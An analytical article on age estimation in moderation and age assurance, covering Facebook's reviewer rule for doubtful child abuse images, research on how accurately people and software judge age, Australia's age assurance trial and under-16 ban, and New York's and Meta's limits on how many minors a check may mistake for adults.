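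The rule affects reporting more than removal. Engadget explains that when Facebook treats the person in an image as an adult, it may still remove the image for breaking its rules, but it does not tell outside authorities. A false acceptance therefore means that nobody outside the company starts looking for the child, even if Facebook removes the picture.

The Times based its report on a training document for reviewers at Accenture, one of Facebook's contractors. According to The Independent's *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges*, reviewers said they saw images affected by the policy every day and risked poor performance reviews if they made too many mistaken reports. They might also have only a few seconds for each decision. These conditions probably made reviewers even less willing to report than the rule alone would have, because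 a mistaken report can be traced to the reviewer, while an unreported child may never be noticed. Auditors were supposed to check every decision, but Krishna found that some approved whatever the first reviewer had chosen.

Apple, Snap and TikTok told the Times that they do the opposite and report a sexual image when they are unsure of the person's age. Their accounts did not include figures on how many of these reports turned out to be about adults.

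Meta, Facebook's parent company, defended the rule in 2022, in its last known public statement on the subject. The company keeps most of its review procedures private, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers still follow the rule.

### Reporting an adult or missing a child

Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, defended the policy partly as a way to protect the privacy of people who post sexual images of adults. The company also argued that false reports can hinder investigations of real abuse. Davis added that it was unclear whether the law would protect Meta if it reported an image by mistake.

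The argument about investigators deserves the most weight. NCMEC received reports of more than 69 million images and videos in 2019, and Krishna describes it as underfunded. One police officer told the Times that she had to choose which cases to pursue by the age of the child. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 doubtful images, of which 100 show minors. If they report them all, investigators have to rule out the 900 that show adults, often with no quick way to do so, but if they report none, nobody investigates the 100 that show minors. Knowing the true share of minors among doubtful images would help most to settle the dispute, but neither side gave a figure in the 2022 coverage.

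Krishna suggests that the rule may also be meant to keep pictures of adults out of the PhotoDNA database. A wrongly classified image there would match every later copy. PhotoDNA's precision would not correct the mistake, because the software checks whether two pictures are the same, not whether the first reviewer judged the age correctly.

Critics of the rule point out that some new images show children who are still being abused, and that a report may be the only thing that leads the police to them. The rule also affects some children more than others. Reviewers can tell that a six-year-old is a child, so the rule applies to adolescents who could pass for adults, especially those who mature early.

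Krishna also suspects that Facebook wanted to look better by reporting less. That suspicion fits poorly with the company's publicity. Meta made 27 million reports in 2021, and a spokesperson told the press that it reported more than all other technology platforms combined. But the total is weak evidence against the critics, because copies of known images could account for most of it.

A reviewer who reports only when fairly sure that the person is a minor is using a cut-off above 50%. By the cost formula given earlier, that makes sense only if reporting an adult is worse than missing a minor. An 80% cut-off makes sense only if it is four times as bad. Apple, Snap and TikTok described something closer to a 20% cut-off, which would mean that missing a minor is four times as bad as reporting an adult.

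Few people would accept the first of those ratios for a single image on its own. Meta's position is more plausible if the harm of reporting an adult includes the harm to other children whose cases wait while investigators examine the adult's picture. That second harm is smaller if investigators can easily set doubtful reports aside. Krishna notes that US law leaves the contents of a report largely to the company, so a platform could presumably mark the person's age as uncertain and let investigators put the report at the back of the queue. This would work like the inconclusive result at an age gate. Reporting an adult would still harm that person's privacy, however, and a report at the back of a very long queue might not help a child much.

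The law requires companies to report "apparent" child sexual abuse material but, as The Independent points out, does not define "apparent". For an ordinary photograph, the offence depends on whether the person really was a minor. A reviewer therefore has to infer true age from apparent age, and the law sets no standard for how sure the reviewer must be. Meta's spokesperson asked lawmakers to set one clear standard for all platforms.

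### How well people judge age from a face

Both policies assume that reviewers can recognise at least the clear cases, but the best-known comparison of people with software suggests that people often misjudge age by several years. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* (Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, Scientific Reports, 2022) used 480 photographs of people aged 20 to 80, with each person photographed once with a neutral expression and once smiling. Thirty students estimated the age of each face they saw, and none saw the same person twice. The researchers then gave the photographs to 21 age estimation programs, including Microsoft's and Amazon's.

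The most relevant results here are for the youngest group, aged 20 to 40, whose average true age was 25. The table shows the mean absolute error and the average overestimate, both in years.

| Faces aged 20–40 | Error, people | Error, software | Overestimate, people | Overestimate, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, neutral | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Women, smiling | 5.0 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
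| Men, neutral | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Men, smiling | 5.3 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

People were more accurate than the software overall, but with young faces they had little advantage unless the face was smiling. A smile added 1.1 years to the students' estimates and 2.4 to the software's, probably because it wrinkles the skin around the eyes. The software averages combine programs that differed widely in accuracy. For smiling young women, one program had an average error of 3.2 years and another 16.3.

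People do not seem to notice how a smile affects their judgments of age. In earlier experiments from the same laboratory, participants judged smiling faces to be older but believed they had judged them to be younger. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to correct for this effect without being shown the evidence.

The human advantage has since largely disappeared. Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) say in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* that the earlier comparison is probably outdated. They tested ten newer open-source models on the neutral faces from the same collection and compared the results with the same students' estimates. For young adults, seven of the ten models had a smaller average error than the students, whose average error was about 4.4 years. The students still did better on faces of people over 70, but that matters little to a moderator trying to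 recognise minors.

The 2026 paper also distinguishes bias, the gap between a person's true age and the average of everyone's guesses, from scatter, how far individual guesses fall from that average. A second reviewer can reduce scatter but will tend to share the bias. Having a person check a software estimate has the same weakness, because people and programs both tend to overestimate the ages of young adults.

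Ganel and colleagues put the usual overestimate for young adults at about four years, somewhat more than the students' results in the table. They attribute it to the same bias towards the middle of the age range that affects software. If that explanation is right, people should overestimate teenagers' ages too. If reviewers made the same errors with a girl of 17 and a half as the students made with young women, and the errors followed a bell curve, the reviewers would judge her to be 18 or over about 61% of the time if her expression was neutral and 69% if she was smiling. These figures don't include the effect of any instruction to treat doubtful cases as adults.

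These percentages are only a rough guide. The faces in the 2022 experiment were all of white people aged 20 or older, and the observers were students with no special training. Facebook's reviewers had more practice and could often see more than a face, but they had less time and worse pictures.

### Why stages of puberty do not give an age

Facebook gave its reviewers a chart of the Tanner scale, which divides puberty into five stages of physical development. The British paediatrician James Tanner and colleagues developed it in the mid-twentieth century by following children in an English children's home from infancy through adolescence. Doctors use it to judge whether a child whose age they know is developing early or late. Reviewers were instead trying to estimate age from the stage of development.

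Tanner objected to that use. In a 1998 letter to the journal Pediatrics, quoted by Krishna, he and Arlan Rosenbloom wrote that "no equations exist" for estimating age from a stage. Children of the same age can be at different stages, so any one stage covers a range of ages. The last stage is the least useful for judging whether someone is under 18, because people can reach it years before that age and remain in it as adults.

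Expert witnesses have nevertheless treated Tanner stage 4 breast development as evidence that someone is under 18. *Tanner stage 4 breast development in adults* (2012) tested this claim. Four clinicians separately classified published images of 547 adult women as stage 4 or stage 5. At least one clinician chose stage 4 for 145 of the women, or 26.5%. (The abstract gives a total of 153, but its counts add up to 145, which matches the percentage.) All four chose stage 4 for only 17 of the women.

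The 26.5% is the share of women whom at least one of the four clinicians might have called immature. A court or platform usually hears from one expert, so the average per clinician is more useful. Averaging the stage 4 ratings across the four clinicians gives 14%, or about one adult woman in seven. The paper concludes that courts should no longer allow such testimony.

A calculation shows how little either stage reveals about someone near 18. The odds that a person is a minor change as follows:

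odds after seeing the stage = odds before × (share of minors at that stage ÷ share of adults at that stage).

Suppose a clinician would place 14% of adult women at stage 4 and the rest at stage 5, and would place 20% of 17-year-old girls at stage 4 and the rest at stage 5. The figures for girls are purely illustrative. If the person was equally likely to be 17 or an adult before the rating, a rating of stage 4 raises the probability that she is a minor from 50% to 59%, and a rating of stage 5 lowers it to 48%. Neither change would justify a confident decision.

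The chart can therefore make an adult look like a minor, as in the 2012 study, or make a minor who has matured early look like an adult. A rule that favours "adult" in doubtful cases makes the second problem worse. Krishna argues that the combination would lead to fewer reports of Black and Hispanic victims and of girls. Most of the children in Tanner's study were white, later research in the United States found that Black and Hispanic children tend to develop earlier, and girls now reach puberty earlier than they did when Tanner collected his data. The three reviewers considered the bias obvious. Krishna's argument is a reasonable inference from research on puberty, but nobody in this account measured how often Facebook missed children from each group.

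Davis replied that the Tanner stage was "just one factor in estimating age" and that reviewers could also consider the face or muscle development. Using more cues is sensible, but specialists have not shown that it solves the problem. In *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009) tested how well different experts could judge the age of sexually mature people in such images. They found major uncertainty about whether someone was over or under 18 and called for "extreme caution" in court.

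Medical training may not help either. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists were no better than lay people at telling adults from minors, and both groups did poorly. The images showed only older adolescents and adults, so the experiment didn't test whether people can recognise a young child. But where Facebook's rule applied, sending the image to a doctor would probably not have settled the matter.

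### What a wrongful report can cost an adult

When a platform reports an image of an adult as child abuse, a private sexual picture goes to a clearinghouse and perhaps to the police. The report may include the username and internet address of the person who posted the picture, and Krishna notes that the company must then preserve the image as evidence. The adult in the picture loses control over who sees it, and the person who posted it, who may be the same adult, may come under suspicion of a serious crime.

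Adults who look young are most at risk of being wrongly reported. The clinicians' ratings suggest that if reviewers treated stage 4 as proof of being under 18, they would wrongly report about one in seven of the adult women whose images they assessed. A rule of reporting every doubtful case could lead to even more wrong reports, since it would also cover women whom the reviewer thought were probably adults.

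In an article published by the Federal Bar Association (2010), defence lawyers describe a US criminal case in which a film performer was mistaken for a minor. They call her "an adult who looked younger than her actual age". The authorities had seized the film from a man named Carlos. The lawyers found the name of the source website in the film, and a simple internet search gave them the performer's real name and date of birth. They contacted her through a social network. She was 23 and confirmed that she had been 19 when she made the films for that site.

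This mistake was unusually easy to correct because the performer was well known and had a public biography. Most adults in private photographs have no such record, and a reviewer with a few seconds per image could not search for one anyway. An investigator might have to identify the person and ask for proof of age, which would intrude on the privacy that Meta said it wanted to protect.

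## Australia's age assurance trial and its under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Unlike Facebook's moderators, these companies can ask a user for more evidence of age. Before the rule took effect, the government commissioned a trial to test whether the technology for age checks was ready. The trial also measured how often software mistakes young adults for minors at each year of age.

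### Who ran the trial and what it covered

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British organisation that tests and certifies age checks, ran the trial and published the results in August 2025. Its testing partner was KJR, according to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*. The Scheme already knew some of the products. It had measured an average error of 1.05 years for 18-year-olds in a 2024 Yoti model, according to Biometric Update's *New ACCS evaluation of Yoti age estimation shows further accuracy gain*. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, reviewed and approved the trial's plan, but his published statement predates the results.

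The trial covered 48 companies and, by the government's count, more than 60 technologies. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025) describes field tests in 11 schools across five states and territories, with about 1,250 to 1,300 participants. "Mystery shoppers" also tried the products as ordinary customers would. Thirteen companies offered age estimation, and the Scheme counted 28,514 tests of facial images. These tests involved far fewer people, presumably because the same photographs went through several products.

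The trial's main finding was that age assurance "can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively". The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* went further, saying the technology was effective in protecting young people from explicit content. The trial tested how well products classified people, not whether they provided that protection. The Scheme also cautioned that it had not set out to check whether every product worked as claimed, assess compliance with the law or recommend a policy.

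### Face estimates at a limit of 16

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) concludes that face-based age estimates are practical if operators allow for error. It says that expecting software to enforce an exact age limit without a buffer or some tolerance for mistakes is "a fundamental misunderstanding". Its combined results for six companies' products at a cut-off of exactly 16 support this.

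| True age | Tests | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |
| 19 | 2,084 | 94% |

Nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed, while 14% of 16-year-olds failed. (The Scheme's text gives 8.5% for the 16-year-olds, which does not match its table.) These figures overstate the industry's performance, because the Scheme left out two other products for "consistent poor performance" at this age limit.

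The Scheme says errors become negligible outside a grey zone of two to three years on either side of a limit. Its own data do not support this for younger children, since a quarter of the under-13s passed as 16 or over. It also says a limit of 13 reliably keeps out 11- and 12-year-olds, but its table for that limit shows 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds passing.

The Scheme's advice on thresholds also confuses true age with estimated age. It observes that products correctly passed at least 95% of people only when those people were about 19 or older, and concludes that operators should set the threshold at 19 or above. But it measured that 95% with a cut-off of 16. With a cut-off of 19, many 19-year-olds would fail, because even a slight underestimate would put them below it. A higher threshold is still a sensible way to keep out 15-year-olds, but operators should not expect 95%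 of 19-year-olds to pass it.

### One product in detail: Yoti at a limit of 18

The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) on Yoti shows how these errors affect young adults. The laboratory test used 2,123 images from a collection of selfies and from the school trials. The software passed anyone whose estimated age was 18 or over, with no buffer. Rescorla and Cooper cite false rejection rates from this test of 53% at age 18, 50% at 19, 32% at 20, 11% at 21 and zero from 22.

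The table below applies the unrounded rates to 1,000 users of each age. The last column gives a 95% range for the number rejected, accounting only for sample size.

| True age | Images tested | Accepted per 1,000 | Rejected per 1,000 | Range for rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 308 | 474 | 526 | 470–580 |
| 19 | 351 | 504 | 496 | 440–550 |
| 20 | 193 | 684 | 316 | 250–380 |
| 21 | 45 | 889 | 111 | 50–240 |
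| 22 | 31 | 1,000 | 0 | 0–110 |

A service with 1,000 users at each of these ages would wrongly reject 1,449 of the 5,000, or 29%. The figures for ages 18 and 19 are fairly reliable. The zero rate at age 22 comes from only 31 images, so the true rate could be as high as one in nine.

More than half of the 18-year-olds failed, even though the average error for them was only 1.0 year. Someone who has just turned 18 fails if the estimate is a few weeks too low. The software also underestimated the age of about half of the 19-year-olds by at least a year, putting them below 18.

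Despite this tendency to underestimate age, 27.1% of 17-year-olds, 15.8% of 16-year-olds and 4.4% of 15-year-olds would pass. Those rates come from 129, 133 and 68 images respectively. In NIST's tests, by contrast, Yoti's first algorithm judged many young adults to be older than they were. Biometric Update attributes the difference between NIST's results and the Scheme's earlier evaluation to the use of mobile phone pictures.

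The school test adds little evidence at this limit. The Age Assurance Technology Trial describes Yoti's performance there as "consistently high", but only 26 pupils took that test and none was 18, so it could not have detected any false rejections.

### Results by sex, skin tone and Indigenous status

The Yoti report has no results by sex. In its summary of all the products, the Scheme says some were less accurate for "female-presenting individuals" near the age limits, but elsewhere it calls parity between the sexes acceptable. Its section on demographic consistency has figures only for skin tone. The lack of results by sex is important because NIST found that most algorithms passed underage girls more often than underage boys.

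The trial classified skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). Across all the products, the average error was 2.55 years for types I–II, 2.60 for types III–IV and 3.01 for types V–VI. The first two groups had about 10,000 tests each and the last about 2,250. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged these differences acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline for detecting discrimination in employment. As applied here, each group's average error had to be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average for the three groups, and the highest ratio was 1.11.

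We can't tell from average errors who passes an age check, but we can calculate the number of mistakes from the error rates and group sizes in the Yoti report.

| Skin type | Under-16s judged 16 or over | Under-18s judged 18 or over | Adults judged under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II (953 images) | 84 of 403 (21%) | 28 of 521 (5%) | 178 of 432 (41%) |
| III–IV (975 images) | 61 of 291 (21%) | 35 of 415 (8%) | 197 of 560 (35%) |
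| V–VI (195 images) | 33 of 89 (37%) | 11 of 109 (10%) | 27 of 86 (31%) |

At a limit of 16, children with the darkest skin passed far more often than the others, with a false acceptance rate 1.4 times the average of the three groups. That would have failed the four-fifths rule if the Scheme had applied it to this error. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference in ages probably doesn't explain all of it, since under-13s made up a similar share of the under-16s in each group, from 29% to 35%. Among adults, those with the palest skin were the most likely to be turned away.

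The evidence on Indigenous Australians is much thinner. Yoti's report lists scenarios such as correctly placing an Aboriginal user in the "18+" bracket and marks each one as a pass, with no sample size or error rate. The Scheme found no consistent or statistically significant evidence that products did worse for First Nations users, but it also called the samples inadequate, so the trial could easily have missed a large difference. The main report nevertheless includes Indigenous people in its headline finding of broadly consistent performance.

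### From a buffer to a document

The trial's answer to uncertain estimates is "successive validation", in which a service starts with the least intrusive check and asks for stronger evidence only if the result is inconclusive. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F Successive Validation* (2025) gives a typical sequence:

1. The service infers the user's age from information such as how long an email address has existed.
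2. If that is inconclusive or suggests an age near the limit, the service asks for a facial estimate.
3. If the estimate falls inside the buffer, the service asks for an official document.

The operator chooses the width of the buffer. Many of the products would not rely on an estimate within two years of the limit. In another of the Scheme's examples, a service with a limit of 18 accepts people who appear to be 21 or over, refuses those who appear to be under 15 and sends everyone in between to another check. Operators can also use the software's stated confidence, for instance by requesting a document if someone appears to be 17 to 19 and the confidence is below 80%.

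Yoti's results suggest that the 15-to-21 buffer would rarely refuse 18- and 19-year-olds outright but would send most of them to a second check. The software estimated only about 1% of them to be under 16, so no more than that would fall below the lower limit of 15. It estimated about half to be under 18, and anyone it placed between 18 and 21 would also need a second check.

Whether they then get in depends largely on their documents. Rescorla and Cooper cite a 2020 US survey in which 15% of 18- and 19-year-olds had no valid government photo ID. At that rate, about 79 of the 526 rejected 18-year-olds in every 1,000 still could not prove their age. If a wider buffer sent all 1,000 to the document check, the number would rise to 150. Australian figures may differ, but the calculation shows why a document cannot be the only fallback.

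Later checks can correct false rejections, but they cannot correct false acceptances, because a minor who passes the first check never reaches the second. For a sequence of three checks, the share of minors who get in is

a₁ + u₁a₂ + u₁u₂a₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the shares accepted at each check, out of those who reach it, and u₁ and u₂ are the shares sent on from the first two. Suppose the first check accepts 5% of 17-year-olds and sends the rest on, the second accepts 2% of those and sends the rest on, and the third accepts 1%. The total is then 7.8%, which is higher than the rate for any single check. The early checks therefore need to be strict about whom they accept, even if that makes them inconclusive for many people.

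The trial did not measure a total for any such sequence. The Age Check Certification Scheme tested individual components but assessed complete sequences using documents, interviews and simulated user journeys. It also found that some operators did not know how to set a buffer.

The checks also reduce privacy, especially for users near the age limit, who have to hand over the most information. The Scheme warned that services might make the later checks routine. It also found that some companies were building tools to let regulators or police retrace how a person had proved their age, which could lead the companies to keep more data than necessary.

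### What the under-16 rule requires

The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. It does not prescribe a technology, but it bars platforms from making a government document the only way to prove age. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, enforces the rule against companies, and children and parents face no penalty.

Choosing a buffer is especially hard when the age limit is 16. The Yoti test applied cut-offs of 16 and 18 to the same photographs, so its results also show what happens if a platform with a limit of 16 sets a challenge age of 18.

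| True age | Images tested | Accepted with a cut-off of 16 | Accepted with a challenge age of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 226 | 16% | 2% |
| 14 | 242 | 35% | 3% |
| 15 | 68 | 57% | 4% |
| 16 | 133 | 80% | 16% |
| 17 | 129 | 95% | 27% |

The two-year buffer stops almost all 15-year-olds. It also sends 84% of 16-year-olds, 73% of 17-year-olds and about half of those aged 18 and 19 to another check. Many of these teenagers have no suitable document. The Scheme suggests that services may need a way to confirm children's ages against school or health records without seeing the records.

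Checking every user's face would affect adults too. The six products in the trial wrongly judged 1.4% of people aged 21 and over to be under 16. At that rate, a platform that checked 10 million adults would wrongly reject about 140,000 of them. It can avoid most of these errors by first using information it already holds, such as whether an account is more than 16 years old.

### Accounts removed and children still online

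AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that, by late June 2026, the government said platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts belonging to under-16s. The government conceded that many children were still using social media. The total doesn't show how many children lost access, because one child can have several accounts. It also doesn't show how often platforms were wrong. To work that out, the public would need to know how many people aged 16 or over lost an account and how many got it back on appeal.

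A survey by the regulator gives a better idea of the rule's effect on children. According to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 42.1% of 803 children aged 10 to 15 had an account on at least one restricted platform in March and April 2026, down from 52.4% in November and December 2025. This fall of about a fifth is probably real, since the margin of error on the later figure is about 3.4 percentage points.

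In the same follow-up, 81.5% of the children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. At least 39% must therefore have done so without their own account, perhaps by watching videos without logging in or by using someone else's account. The rule covers holding an account, so this use does not necessarily breach it, but it does limit how much the rule can protect children.

The rule also faces a challenge in court. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that hearings were due in November.

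### Bad estimates or no checks

A 14-year-old might still have an account because the platform never checked the child's age, or because its software judged the child to be 16 or over. Some children also evade the checks. These problems need different remedies, since better software helps only if platforms use it, and larger fines would not make its estimates more accurate.

The trial's results allow a rough estimate of how many children could have kept accounts through estimation errors alone. With a cut-off at exactly 16, the six products passed an average of 57% of 13-to-15-year-olds, with each year of age weighted equally. If platforms had checked every existing account this way and relied on nothing else, the share of children with accounts would have fallen from 52.4% to about 30%, assuming one account per child. The share would have been higher if children had several accounts, because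 each platform's check would have given them another chance to pass. The survey's 42.1% could therefore reflect estimation errors, missing checks or both.

A platform's settings can also blur the distinction. If it uses a face estimator with a cut-off of exactly 16 and no further check, it can truthfully say that it checks ages. But the trial's results were public before the rule took effect, so the platform should know that this setting lets most 15-year-olds through. The failure comes from using the estimate without a buffer, which the platform could correct without better software.

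The government has mainly blamed the companies. In June 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they were "not doing enough to comply" and announced plans to double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. Reuters' *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026) reports that the regulator would also gain the power to demand evidence of what platforms had done to keep under-16s from getting accounts. This evidence could include board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

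The proposed powers may matter more than the larger fine. AdNews reports that they would extend to other companies involved in the checks, including age assurance providers and app stores. The regulator could then compare a platform's description of its checks with the provider's records. To tell bad estimates from missing checks, the regulator would need to know how many accounts each platform checked, the method and threshold it used, and the results, including how many rejected users later proved they were 16 or over.

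## Error limits written into law: New York's rules and the Meta settlement

Australia's law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" but doesn't specify how many mistakes are acceptable. Two American documents set numerical limits in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, released final rules limiting how many minors an age check may mistake for adults. On 26 August, a federal judge in California approved a settlement in which Meta accepted its own limits for Instagram and Facebook. Neither document limits how many adults a check may mistake for minors.

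### New York's limits

New York's rules implement the state's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act of 2024 and take effect on 25 January 2027. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not show minors a feed personalised from their data and past behaviour, or send them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* explains that the rules cover platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds. According to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a platform must still offer minors the service without the personalised feed.

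The central provision is called the "accuracy minimum". As quoted in Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*, it requires a false acceptance rate "equal to or less than" 0.1% for ages 0 to 7, 1% for ages 8 to 13, 2% for ages 14 and 15, 8% for age 16 and 15% for age 17. The rate excludes inconclusive results and users who fail or refuse to provide the requested data.

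Good software can meet these limits if the platform uses a buffer. At a challenge age of 25, the Idemia, Innovatrics and ROC algorithms compared earlier stayed within the limits for ages 14 to 17 on NIST's office photographs, while those from Neurotechnology and the Czech Technical University did not. Without a buffer, Yoti's software accepted nearly twice as many 16- and 17-year-olds in the Australian trial as New York allows.

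The generous limit for 17-year-olds also lets a platform set a lower challenge age and so reject fewer young adults, though no platform is required to do so. For Incode's first-round algorithm, relaxing the limit from 1% to 10% lowered the necessary challenge age by six years.

Each limit applies to a whole age group, so a method such as Innovatrics's can comply even if its error rate for one demographic group exceeds the limit.

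### The second standard and inconclusive results

A check could meet the accuracy minimum by rarely giving an answer. Suppose a check of 1,000 people aged 17 classifies 10 as adults and 90 as minors, and is inconclusive for the other 900. Excluding the inconclusive results, the false acceptance rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, which is within the limit.

New York therefore has a "total accuracy minimum", which counts false acceptances and inconclusive results together. In this example the combined rate is 91%, far above the limit. The 2025 draft, as quoted by Rescorla and Cooper, used the same percentages for both standards. Every method had to meet the first standard, and each platform had to offer at least one method that also met the total accuracy minimum. The final rules keep both standards, according to Inside Privacy.

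The second standard's effect on facial estimation depends on which results count as inconclusive. On a platform with a challenge age of 25, the software might estimate a 17-year-old to be 20. If that result is inconclusive, it counts against the platform. Rescorla and Cooper note that even the best algorithms in NIST's tests had more than a 25% chance of estimating a 17-year-old to be 18 or over, so no facial estimator could keep the combined rate within 15%. If the result counts as "minor", only estimates of 25 or over count against the platform, and Idemia's combined rate could be about 2%. The draft was unclear, but its examples suggested the second reading.

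That reading gives platforms a reason to label doubtful cases "minor". The label is correct for a 17-year-old and improves the platform's score, but for a 20-year-old with the same apparent age it is a false rejection, which neither standard counts. Software that labelled every user a minor would have no false acceptances and no inconclusive results, so it would meet both standards.

### Testing and appeals

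An accredited outside body must certify each method every year. The tests must also measure false rejections, even though the rules set no limit on them. Users must have at least one way to prove their age, and at least one way to appeal, without a government document.

Showing that a method meets the lowest limit, 0.1%, takes a large test. If a method's actual false acceptance rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no errors among n young children would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 3,000. For the 1% limit, about 300 children with no errors would be enough. The draft asked for "statistically significant" results based on New York's population. Rescorla and Cooper objected that statistical significance is for testing hypotheses, not for measuring a single rate, and that precision depends on the size of the sample, not on the state's population. They suggested a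 stated margin of error at a stated confidence level.

The rules also require each method to detect at least 98% of attempts to get round it. Rescorla and Cooper criticised this figure in the draft rules because the measured detection rate depends on which kinds of attempt the tester includes, and because platforms might collect more personal data to reach 98%. They proposed requiring appropriate steps against the most common kinds instead, but New York kept the percentage.

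Platforms may have few certifiers to choose from at first. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the Australian trial, described itself in *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (July 2026) as the only accredited body then offering certification against the two international standards that New York names. Platforms must keep test results for ten years, but neither they nor the certifier has to publish them. In the Australian trial, readers could see from the published tables that some of the Scheme's conclusions did not match its data. Outsiders will not be able to check conclusions this way in New York unless someone releases the reports.

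### What Meta agreed to

The settlement ended a lawsuit in which states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by young people. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the maximum payments at $17.2 billion over ten years. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, the settlement covers the District of Columbia, four territories and every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. That includes New York, where Meta will probably have to satisfy both the settlement's limits and the state's own.

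Within a year, Meta must apply at least one age assurance method to every user in those places and classify each as under 13, 13 to 17, or an adult. It must delete the accounts of users under 13. Those aged 13 to 17 get teen accounts, with a default limit of two hours a day across both apps and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. except for messaging.

Methods that other companies sell must meet a stricter schedule of limits on false acceptance than Meta's own methods. Meta cannot avoid the stricter schedule by building or buying a copy, because a functionally identical method also counts as commercial.

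| True age | New York | Commercial methods at Meta, after one year | Meta's own methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1% (ages 8–13 together) | 3% (ages 13–15 together) | 7% | 5% |
| 14–15 | 2% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16 | 8% | 10% (ages 16–17 together) | 14% | 10% |
| 17 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

EFF says the two-year limit for ages 13 to 15 is 3% for both kinds of method, but the clause it quotes sets a limit of 5% for Meta's own methods.

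Fortune (2026) reports that Meta combines visual cues from pictures with analysis of users' text and interactions to find underage accounts. This makes apparent age one piece of evidence among several, which should help when a face is hard to judge. But an account's pictures may not show its owner. A mother who posts photographs of her children could look like a child to such a system, and a 14-year-old who posts pictures of older friends could look like an adult, unless the other evidence outweighs the pictures.

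When Meta removes someone for being under 13, it must also check the ages of that person's friends. This makes sense because children often know other children. The base rate of minors is therefore higher among those friends than among users in general, so the same uncertain estimate is more likely to indicate a minor.

The settlement also covers some users who have already passed the age check. If a user's behaviour suggests that they evaded the check and are likely to be a teenager, Meta must ask for another check or treat the user as a teenager. This could catch some of the false acceptances that a sequence of checks would otherwise miss. However, the clause EFF quotes covers suspected evasion, so it may not apply to a 17-year-old whom the software simply misjudged to be an adult.

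### Why the two schedules cannot be ranked

The Canadian law professor Geist (2026) writes that the settlement goes further than any legislation in specifying acceptable error, and thinks it may become the standard in practice. New York's limits appeared a month earlier and distinguish more ages, though they are regulations made under a law rather than legislation in the narrow sense. The settlement looks stricter than New York's rules for 17-year-olds and more lenient for 14- and 15-year-olds.

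Even these comparisons are unreliable, because the two rates exclude different cases. New York leaves out inconclusive results and missing data. The settlement's clause leaves out "method circumvention" and does not mention inconclusive results. The table compares two hypothetical methods, each tested on 500 16-year-olds and 500 17-year-olds, none of whom tries to evade the check. It assumes that New York removes inconclusive results from the number tested and that the settlement keeps them.

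| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-year-olds accepted | 40 | 25 |
| 17-year-olds accepted | 70 | 40 |
| Inconclusive results | None | 250 at each age |
| New York's rate at 16 (limit 8%) | 8% | 10% |
| New York's rate at 17 (limit 15%) | 14% | 16% |
| Settlement's rate at 16–17 (limit 10%) | 11% | 6.5% |

Method A meets New York's accuracy minimum but breaks the settlement's limit, and Method B does the reverse, so neither set of limits is stricter for every product.

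The limits are also hard to compare because their age bands differ. New York's 1% limit covers everyone from 8 to 13. Assuming equal numbers at each age, a method that made no mistakes with 8-to-12-year-olds could accept 6% of 13-year-olds and still average 1%. If it also accepted 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, its average for ages 13 to 15 would be 3.3%, slightly above the settlement's limit for commercial methods. If it accepted 1% of 13-year-olds instead of 6%, that average would be 1.7%. A fair comparison would need results for each year of age, with inconclusive results and evasion reported separately.

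### What happens when nobody knows

The two regimes also seem to make opposite assumptions about users of unknown age. In New York, a platform may presume a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other actual knowledge that the user is a minor. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* describes this as one of several places where the rules balance child protection against adults' access. Under the settlement, Meta must treat new users as teenagers if no method has assessed their age within 14 days.

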